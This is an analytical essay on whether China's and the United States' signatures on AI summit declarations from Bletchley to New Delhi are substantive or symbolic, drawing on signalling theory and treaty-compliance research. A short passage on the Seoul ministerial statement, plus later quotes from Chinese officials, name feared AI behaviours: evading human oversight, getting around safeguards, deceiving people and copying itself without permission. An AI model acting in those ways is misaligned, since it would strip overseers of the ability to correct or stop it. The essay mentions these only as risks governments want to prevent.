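# China and international AI safety declarations: substance or symbol?

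## What are the AI safety declarations, and which has China signed?

The AI safety declarations are joint statements that governments have issued at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The summits were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. China signed the texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the government texts from Seoul. The United States and Britain signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, but refused to sign in Paris.

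A declaration in this sense is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty and has no enforcement mechanism. A government can stop following it without formally withdrawing. States that ratify a treaty, by contrast, take on obligations under international law, and the other parties can hold them responsible for a breach.

The summits grew out of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 therefore no longer counts as one in 2026. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the term slightly more broadly to include specialised systems whose harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

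The United States and China dominate the building of frontier AI systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's figures for computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers: the United States has roughly 75%, China roughly 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. A common rule on frontier AI would therefore leave out a leading developer if either country did not sign, however many other governments did. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that frontier development happens in the United States, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else".

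### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain officially lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union as signatories to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the agreement the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

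The signatories warned that people may deliberately misuse frontier models, and that developers may lose control of a model whose behaviour does not match what humans intend. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They also wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. China agreed to that wording, which is much starker than anything it has signed at a summit since.

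The declaration's commitments are weaker than its description of the risks. Governments resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding frontier risks and to "as appropriate act" on them. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to continue a global dialogue. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific, evidence-based understanding of the risks and for each country to develop its own risk-based rules. Approaches could differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The text uses the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times, and its only dated commitment to further action is to meet again in 2024.

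The declaration does not require developers to submit models, or anything else, to anyone. In it, governments affirm that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourage them to be open about their plans. Secondary accounts sometimes make the declaration sound firmer than it is. For example, *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the signatories called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

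The second day at Bletchley produced a narrower text on testing. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union met with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. Neither China nor any Chinese company was among the participants. CSIS notes that Britain had invited China only to the ministerial meeting. From the first summit onward, China was therefore part of the wider group but not the smaller one.

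### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, where governments agreed on three texts. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the first day, and ministers adopted a longer statement the next day.

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex to the Seoul Declaration, has the same signatories as the Bletchley testing statement, ten countries and the EU. The hosts had kept the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' session. China was therefore absent when leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, so the declaration should not be counted among the texts that China turned down. The UK government's copy of the declaration includes a call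 to "protect and promote democratic values". That phrase does not appear in the ministers' statement, the only Seoul government text from a meeting that China attended, so it does not explain why China's signature is missing there.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most specific text in the series. In it, ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Severe risks could include a model giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Such evasion could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Ministers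 also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models, and set a target of producing proposals on thresholds before the next summit, in France. The wording is still weak ("plan to", "with the ambition of"), but an outsider could at least check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, and The Independent also reported that China took part in the talks and did not sign. China's refusal is well documented, but its motive is not, and not signing is poor evidence of an objection. Brazil and Ireland, both on the Bletchley list, are also missing from the Seoul statement, while Mexico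 and New Zealand are new to it. Companies made separate promises in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which do not bind any government.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Safety was now one of several subjects. CSIS had expected this in 2024, when French officials described safety as one of five topics.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) prioritizes access to AI, trustworthy and open systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. One short paragraph covers trust and safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the resulting voluntary commitments, and undertake to keep addressing AI's risks to the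 integrity of information. The statement does not mention severe-risk thresholds, catastrophic harm or models that escape control. By signing, China commended the Seoul summit, whose ministerial statement it had left unsigned nine months earlier. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Separate declarations cover military AI, and China declined to sign one of them in September 2024, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

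Press counts of the Paris signatories vary, partly because of how the host listed them. The French president's press service first issued a list of 73 entries, which includes Estonia twice and mixes states with the United Nations, universities, the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer group. Without the duplicate, it contains 57 countries. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and drops the institutions, which leaves 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China Daily (2025) used that total, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* put the figure at 64. Every list includes China and omits the United States and Britain.

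Vice premier Zhang Guoqing represented China and told the summit that Beijing was willing to work with others on security and share its achievements in AI, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025). Washington gave no immediate reason for its refusal. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters that talks were continuing and that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". This general rule leaves open which part of the text Britain thought was against its interest.

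### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in the Global South. The United States and China both endorsed its New Delhi Declaration, which was released on 21 February, a day later than most people expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

Published totals for the New Delhi Declaration range from 88 to 92 because more endorsers joined after it was announced. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, with Bangladesh added. Three days after the first announcement, the total was 91 because Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined,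 according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, for a total of 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China is on the list, as are Britain, the United States, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

China signed the Delhi summit's declaration but had very little presence there. Perrigo, reporting from the summit for TIME, called China "all but absent" and pointed out that the event fell in the week of Chinese New Year and that India is a strategic adversary. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is more measured in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It found that the delegation was smaller than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and also suggested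 the holiday as one possible cause. The delegation's leader was also lower in rank. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the group in Delhi, while a vice premier had gone to Paris, where China also launched its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

China was quiet in Delhi, but Chinese experts had helped draft what it signed. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (2026), reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, sat in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. A colleague, Wang Jingyu, attended a side event on the science of frontier safety. Chen gave a plenary speech and met other delegations.

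### From "resolve" to "take note"

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only two summit texts that both the United States and China have signed. Neither requires much, and the subject changed considerably in the 27 months between them.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main operative verbs | "resolve" (four times), "affirm", "encourage" | "take note of" (six times), "recognize" (six times) |
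| Firmest undertaking | "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity |
| Objects of the verbs | Frontier risks, safety research, risk-based national policies | Access to AI resources, use cases, skills, energy efficiency, science |
| Worst outcome in the text | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| The word "voluntary" | Absent | Ten times |

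The items that governments took note of in Delhi include a charter for spreading access to AI, a shared collection of successful applications, and guiding principles for retraining workers. Taking note of something requires no further action, whereas resolving to do something announces an intention that critics can later ask about. The declaration describes nearly all of these items as voluntary, and some as non-binding too, so a government that endorsed it and then did nothing would be in full compliance.

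The subject changed between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. At Bletchley, governments said it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks and of actions to address them. In Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi text. IAPS makes a similar observation about the absence of "frontier" and describes the language as largely aspirational and drawn from past UN resolutions. Meanwhile, in the same city, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

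Not everyone regards this shift as a loss. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing firm Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that she liked the Indian framing because it made welfare and human flourishing credible subjects for an AI summit. The shift also follows from who takes part. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. As more governments sign, and more of them lack frontier developers of their own, access and development are likely to displace catastrophic risk, whether or not China wants that.

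### Between the summits

China's record is mixed on the follow-up to Bletchley that took place outside the summit texts. It joined the expert panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the panel for the first edition (Bengio, 2025), which lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee.

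China seems to have stayed in that process longer than the United States. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes Yi for China and Abby Warren, a Department of Commerce lawyer, for the United States. The list of nominating countries in Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still includes China but no longer includes the United States. The commitment is light, since panel members gave only technical feedback and the panel endorses no policy. But Britain's terms for the panel say members will share and promote the findings in their own countries, which is a small task but more concrete than most of what governments promised in the declarations.

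China is outside the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network grew out of the leaders' annex in Seoul and first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings, but China was not a formal member, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

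The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain. UK AISI (2026) lists the same ten members after a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The United States therefore remains in the network, which does technical testing, but is no longer on the list of countries behind the scientific report. China is on that list but is not a member of the network.

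China's absence from the network may not have been its own choice. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists China's inclusion as a difficulty because the United States and its allies might be reluctant to accept it. On the Chinese side, Li and Li (2024) objected that others were setting global norms without a country central to the technology. Their opinion piece, *Can't leave China out of AI*, appeared in the state-owned China Daily two weeks before the San Francisco meeting.

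### The pattern of signatures

| Text | Official list | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley safety testing statement (2023) | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the session | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the session | Signed | Signed |
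| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Present, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Statement (2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Signed | Signed | Signed |

China has signed three of the four texts that came out of meetings it attended. It did not sign the one with thresholds and a target date. The table is consistent with the view that China signs vague texts and avoids specific ones, but that view depends on this one case, and nobody has documented why China did not sign.

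Many of China's other absences were largely other governments' decisions, because the hosts did not invite China to the leaders' sessions and the institute network grew from those sessions. Exclusion cannot explain China's absence from the ministerial statement, since China was present at that meeting.

Another explanation is that Beijing favours broad, UN-centred diplomacy in which developing countries have a large voice. IAPS describes China as a continuing champion of multilateral AI governance, and Chen's speech in Delhi focused on a UN resolution about building capacity and on support for the Global South. The Paris and New Delhi texts suit that position well. After Paris, China Daily quoted analysts who said America's refusal to sign made President Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. China went further in July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement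 in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Bletchley fits this explanation less well, because China signed even though the summit was British-led, involved 28 countries and focused on frontier AI.

US decisions to sign have followed the change of government more closely than any change in the texts. The Biden administration signed everything at Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris a few weeks after taking office. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same week that its representative, Michael Kratsios, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions were compatible because the declaration doesn't govern anything. But the Paris statement was hardly more demanding, and the US and UK still rejected it, so weak demands alone don't explain why a country signs.

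## How can a substantive commitment be told from a symbolic one?

A commitment is substantive to the extent that it changes what a government does, and symbolic to the extent that the government would have acted the same way without it. The AI declarations are hard to judge mostly because nobody can observe what a government would have done had it not signed.

Commitments fall on a scale from symbolic to substantive. After signing a declaration, a government might pass a law it had never planned, bring a planned law forward by a year, or change one clause. A declaration can also have effects outside domestic policy. Officials who negotiate the text meet their counterparts and learn whom to call. They also agree on shared language. Since Bletchley, Chinese and American officials can point to a text in which both governments named the same frontier risks. A declaration with only these diplomatic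 effects is mostly symbolic, but not entirely.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A government that plans to ignore a safety promise can sign it as easily as one that plans to keep it, so other governments learn little from the signature. A costly signal is an act that a government or company would be unlikely to take unless it intended to keep its promise.

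In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to signal their interests. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which they must pay for at the start whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that their own public will punish them if they back down. Fearon calls these penalties audience costs. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he noted that real leaders do not always fit this logic, which he considered a puzzle.

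According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, the distinction between signalling and commitment separated two ideas that scholars had often confused. Signalling reveals what a government already wants, while commitment changes what it will find worthwhile later. A declaration could do either, both or neither.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It lists four mechanisms:

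| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
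| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A summit declaration belongs in the top row, if anywhere. But it ties a government's hands only if someone will punish a breach, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone would in either China or the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. The paper finds that it is unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it.

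Scholars have usually argued that states without competitive national elections, such as China, find it harder to create audience costs. *Autocratic Audience Costs* disputes this, arguing that much depends on whether domestic political groups can and will coordinate to punish a leader for backing down, and on whether they regard backing down as bad. Chinese leaders may therefore be able to make binding commitments on some subjects, but probably not through a loosely worded paragraph about frontier risks, because it gives a domestic audience so little to hold them to.

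Patell and Guest describe two further problems that are worse for AI than for most subjects. First, standard signalling models treat a state's intentions as fixed, but leaders change and so do their aims. The US signatures at Bletchley and Seoul, for example, were evidence about the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. Second, power can shift, so a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a government that AI has since made far richer and stronger than its rivals.

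Even so, a statement can sometimes be informative when making it requires no sacrifice. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that even a private threat can carry information, because the state making it knows it may change how others see its intentions and chooses to make it anyway. This helps less with safety declarations. A government has a reason not to make threats lightly because they may provoke the other side, but a promise to cooperate on safety provokes almost nobody, so insincere governments have little reason to hold back.

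### Soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has delegated authority to interpret. Soft law relaxes one or more of these features, so the text may be vaguer, the obligation weaker, or the third party's authority smaller or missing.

The AI declarations have neither of the other two features, so they differ much only in precision. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most precise, and the New Delhi Declaration is among the least precise.

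Abbott and Snidal emphasise that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, so choosing one is poor evidence of bad faith. A sincere government might choose one because AI changes faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, or because its legislature would never ratify a treaty. An insincere government would also choose one, because it is easy to abandon.

### Why a good record proves little

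Checking whether signatories kept a declaration can be a misleading test of its substance, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion.

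They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

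Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. They mostly sign agreements they can keep without much trouble, and they tend to commit to what they already intended to do. Compliance would therefore be high even if signing had no effect, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that signing changed what governments did. This is a selection effect, which arises when the people whose choices create a case also influence its outcome (Fearon 2002).

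Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, but its signatories broke it repeatedly, so a count of violations alone would rank it below SALT II.

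Deeper agreements, which require larger changes in behavior, also need stronger enforcement. In one illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating on a joint reduction. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. AI declarations carry no penalties, so if the model applies to them, they can sustain only promises that governments have little reason to break.

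The model applies where each side would gain by cheating while the other complies. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument loses its force if such situations are much rarer than game theorists assume. AI safety seems to include some commitments that fit the model and some that don't. A government that learns how to keep control of its own models benefits even if its rival learns nothing, so a promise to do that research may need no enforcement. A promise to delay a powerful model is more likely to need it, because the rival could use the delay to catch up.

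### Can a signature change anything at all?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of signing concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that the commitment changes governments' conduct because breaking it damages their reputation with investors. In the original estimates, signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

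But states may comply because of whatever led them to sign, rather than because they signed. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined this possibility using the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only once they had largely removed their restrictions. von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Healthy and sick people choose differently, so comparing those who took the drug with those who didn't reveals little about its effect.

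After correcting statistically for unmeasured motives, such as a real commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein found a much smaller effect. Signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a state's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. On this reading, the treaty mainly screens out governments that would cheat, because joining takes enough effort to deter them. Membership is therefore informative even though it constrains members very little.

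Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government may remove its restrictions because it is about to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty. They also argued that von Stein's correction rests on strong assumptions and is statistically unsound. They instead matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and similar economies, and found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

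That interval is wide, and matching cannot rule out that the paired countries had different, unobserved motives. In a later review of the field, Simmons called the available remedies for selection "highly imperfect". The exchange supports some constraining effect, at least in the early years, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

Article VIII is also much more demanding than any AI declaration. It is legally binding, IMF staff consult regularly with members, and the Fund expects countries to meet the standard before they join. The New Delhi Declaration has none of these features, so it can do little to constrain its 92 endorsers, and it cannot screen them because it has no entry requirement.

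### What a signature is worth: an invented example

An easy act, such as signing a declaration, reveals little about whether a government is sincere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 governments are sincere about AI safety and 100 are not, and that 95 of the sincere governments and 85 of the insincere ones sign a declaration. Of the 180 signatories, 95 are sincere, so learning that a government signed raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to about 53%.

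A harder commitment would be to hold back a leading national model until foreign experts have tested it. Suppose 40 out of 100 sincere governments would do this, and 5 out of 100 insincere ones. Then 40 of the 45 governments that do it, or about 89%, are sincere.

| What the government does | Sincere | Insincere | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the declaration | 95% | 85% | 53% |
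| Does not sign | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Takes the costly step | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Does not take the costly step | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Insincere governments sign declarations nearly as often as sincere ones, so each signature only slightly raises the probability that a government is sincere. Even if three signatures counted as independent evidence, they would raise that probability to just 58%.

Refusing to sign is more informative than signing in this example because so few sincere governments refuse. Real refusals are harder to interpret, as the absence of Brazil and Ireland from the Seoul Ministerial Statement suggests. Most sincere governments in the example never take the demanding step, so failing to take it is evidence of insincerity but not proof.

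### Five tests

These arguments lead to five questions for any promise on AI safety, whoever made it.

| Test | Question | Near the symbolic end | Near the substantive end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specificity | Could a critic name an act that would break the promise? | "As appropriate" | A threshold, a deadline or a named duty |
| 2. Cost | What does the government give up by keeping it? | Nothing it wanted | Money, speed, secrecy or military advantage |
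| 3. Change | Did its conduct change after it signed? | It continued as before | It took a new course |
| 4. Cause | Would the change have happened without the signature? | The plans are older than the text | Officials altered their plans because of the text |
| 5. Checking | Can outsiders tell whether it is keeping the promise? | Only its own word is available | Public records or outside inspection |

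Two tests of a substantive commitment, whether it is specific and whether compliance can be checked, come partly from Simmons's account of why the IMF's Article VIII made it harder for governments to reverse policy. The article set a clear written standard, made members' policies visible, and gave outsiders such as investors grounds to complain. Checking matters even without penalties, because a government that expects to be found out has less to gain from cheating. What a government must give up to comply is a rough guide to the depth of its commitment.

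The test for change needs a baseline from well before the signature. An observer who started measuring on the day of signing would have missed most of the shift that von Stein found. The test also misses a promise's effect when nothing visibly changes. A promise can work by keeping a government from doing something it would otherwise have done, as when an Article VIII member does not reimpose old restrictions during a crisis.

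The hardest test is whether a declaration caused a policy. There are too few countries and summits for statistics to help much, which leaves documentary evidence. If Chinese regulators had drafted a rule before the Bletchley summit, the declaration did not produce it. A draft that changed after the summit, with officials citing the declaration as the reason, would be much better evidence of its influence. If countries that did not sign adopted similar rules at the same time, something else probably prompted the rules, such as the release of a more capable model.

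The results of these tests can't be added up into a score. SALT II was specific because it set numerical limits on weapons, but it required little that either side had not already planned. A promise that is specific and can be checked but fails the other tests may only describe the status quo. If a promise would require sacrifice but can't be checked, the party making it may not intend to keep it.

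### Are vague texts a necessary first step?

Defenders of the declarations can object that these tests are too demanding this early. On this view, rivals who distrust each other cannot begin with inspections, so they have to begin with something nobody minds signing. Vague wording may also reflect honest uncertainty. Tørstad and Wiborg, in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, distinguish deliberate ambiguity from governments' uncertainty about what they can achieve. They argue that uncertain governments promise less because they worry about the consequences of falling short. Governments have good reason to be similarly cautious about frontier AI because it is so unpredictable.

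There is some historical evidence that weak arrangements can grow into strong ones, including in the work of the sceptics. Downs and colleagues describe how the world trade system deepened over time. Under the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, adopts rulings unless every member objects. European integration followed a similar path as member states strengthened their common court. In both cases, though, enforcement grew along with ambition. Both also began as binding treaties, so they started from a stronger position than any AI declaration.

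Observers can test the first-step argument. If it is right, later texts should add a number, a deadline or a duty to earlier ones. Governments should use the contacts they made at summits when something goes wrong, and they should use the shared vocabulary in their domestic rules. Verification should improve as the promises get harder to keep. The best evidence would be a demanding agreement whose negotiators could show that they relied on an earlier vague one.

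The summit texts have not followed that path so far. Only the Seoul Ministerial Statement took the next step, without China, and later texts retreated from it. But the next step could also come through domestic rules or direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and progress there would support the argument.

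## What do Beijing and Washington want from shared AI safety statements?

Both governments have reasons to sign an AI safety statement that have little to do with safety. Observers offer five explanations for China's signatures: its leaders fear a catastrophe, they want status and influence over the rules, they want to lead developing countries through the United Nations, they hope for relief from US export controls, or signing requires very little of them. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad or giving foreign users access to it, and here they mainly cover advanced AI chips.

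Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a foreign ministry may have different reasons from a science ministry. The explanations matter because they predict different behaviour once keeping a promise requires concessions. A government that feared losing control of AI would make them to get a better rule, while one that mainly wanted recognition would have little reason to do more than sign the statement.

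### What China has said it wants

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI. In January 2025 a vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious, severe danger that people ignore. He offered to help write robust rules under the UN. China signed the Paris statement a few weeks later.

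The most detailed Chinese proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 13 proposals in it, including emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise. These ideas are more concrete than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. But the conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and Concordia AI could find no government body responsible for carrying it out.

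At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. A year later it existed on paper as the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founders signed their agreement on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping opened that year's conference the next day. He was a higher-ranking speaker than Li, who had spoken there in the two previous years.

### Fear of catastrophe

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the Shanghai audience that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which warned of the same danger, but its leader named that danger in public two years later.

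Some of the people who advise Chinese leaders have been more specific. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in a conference speech that July that systems in charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng gave the speech after the briefing, so it is only indirect evidence of what the leaders heard. Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI and helps write standards, warned at the same conference that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

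Warnings like these are easy to make. MIRI also compiled its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, and much of it quotes scientists who don't speak for the state. Better evidence comes from what officials and their advisers say when they aren't addressing a foreign audience. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled asking people involved in Chinese AI policy about these safety issues in September 2025. They told him that the issues were on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about them. Sheehan himself thought safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. The government seems to be still making up its mind, which doesn't quite fit either the hopeful or the cynical reading.

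"Control" is also an ambiguous word in Chinese policy. Sheehan describes a pattern in which the government first controls a new technology's effects on public speech, then uses the technology to upgrade the economy, and only then deals with its wider social effects. For AI, the first phase ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. An official who calls for "controllable" AI may therefore have censorship in mind, though Xi's reference to loss of control is harder to explain as a concern about censorship.

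Sheehan and Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, disagreed about how far Beijing shares American fears. Sheehan tentatively suggested that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists using AI to build weapons, because it sees the United States as its main enemy. Gewirtz replied that the Communist Party plans obsessively for worst cases, and that its relative calm came from assumptions about AI's capabilities that may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, more capable models should make Beijing more worried about misuse. There was some sign of this in October 2026, when China's commerce ministry warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure and core government systems. But the ministry was defending new export controls at the time and needed a security reason for them.

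### Status, the UN and the developing world

Gewirtz, who took part in the Biden administration's effort to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda, attributes China's eventual agreement partly to status. In this account, Beijing agreed after it realised that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership. A shared statement with Washington presents China as an equal and addresses the Chinese complaint about being left out while others set the norms.

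China took part in drafting the New Delhi summit's text but kept a low profile at the summit itself, which fell during a national holiday. This fits better with wanting influence over the text than with wanting status, since a government that cared mostly about status would probably have made more of the summit despite the holiday. Influence over the text is useful even when nobody notices it, because later texts tend to reuse the wording of earlier ones.

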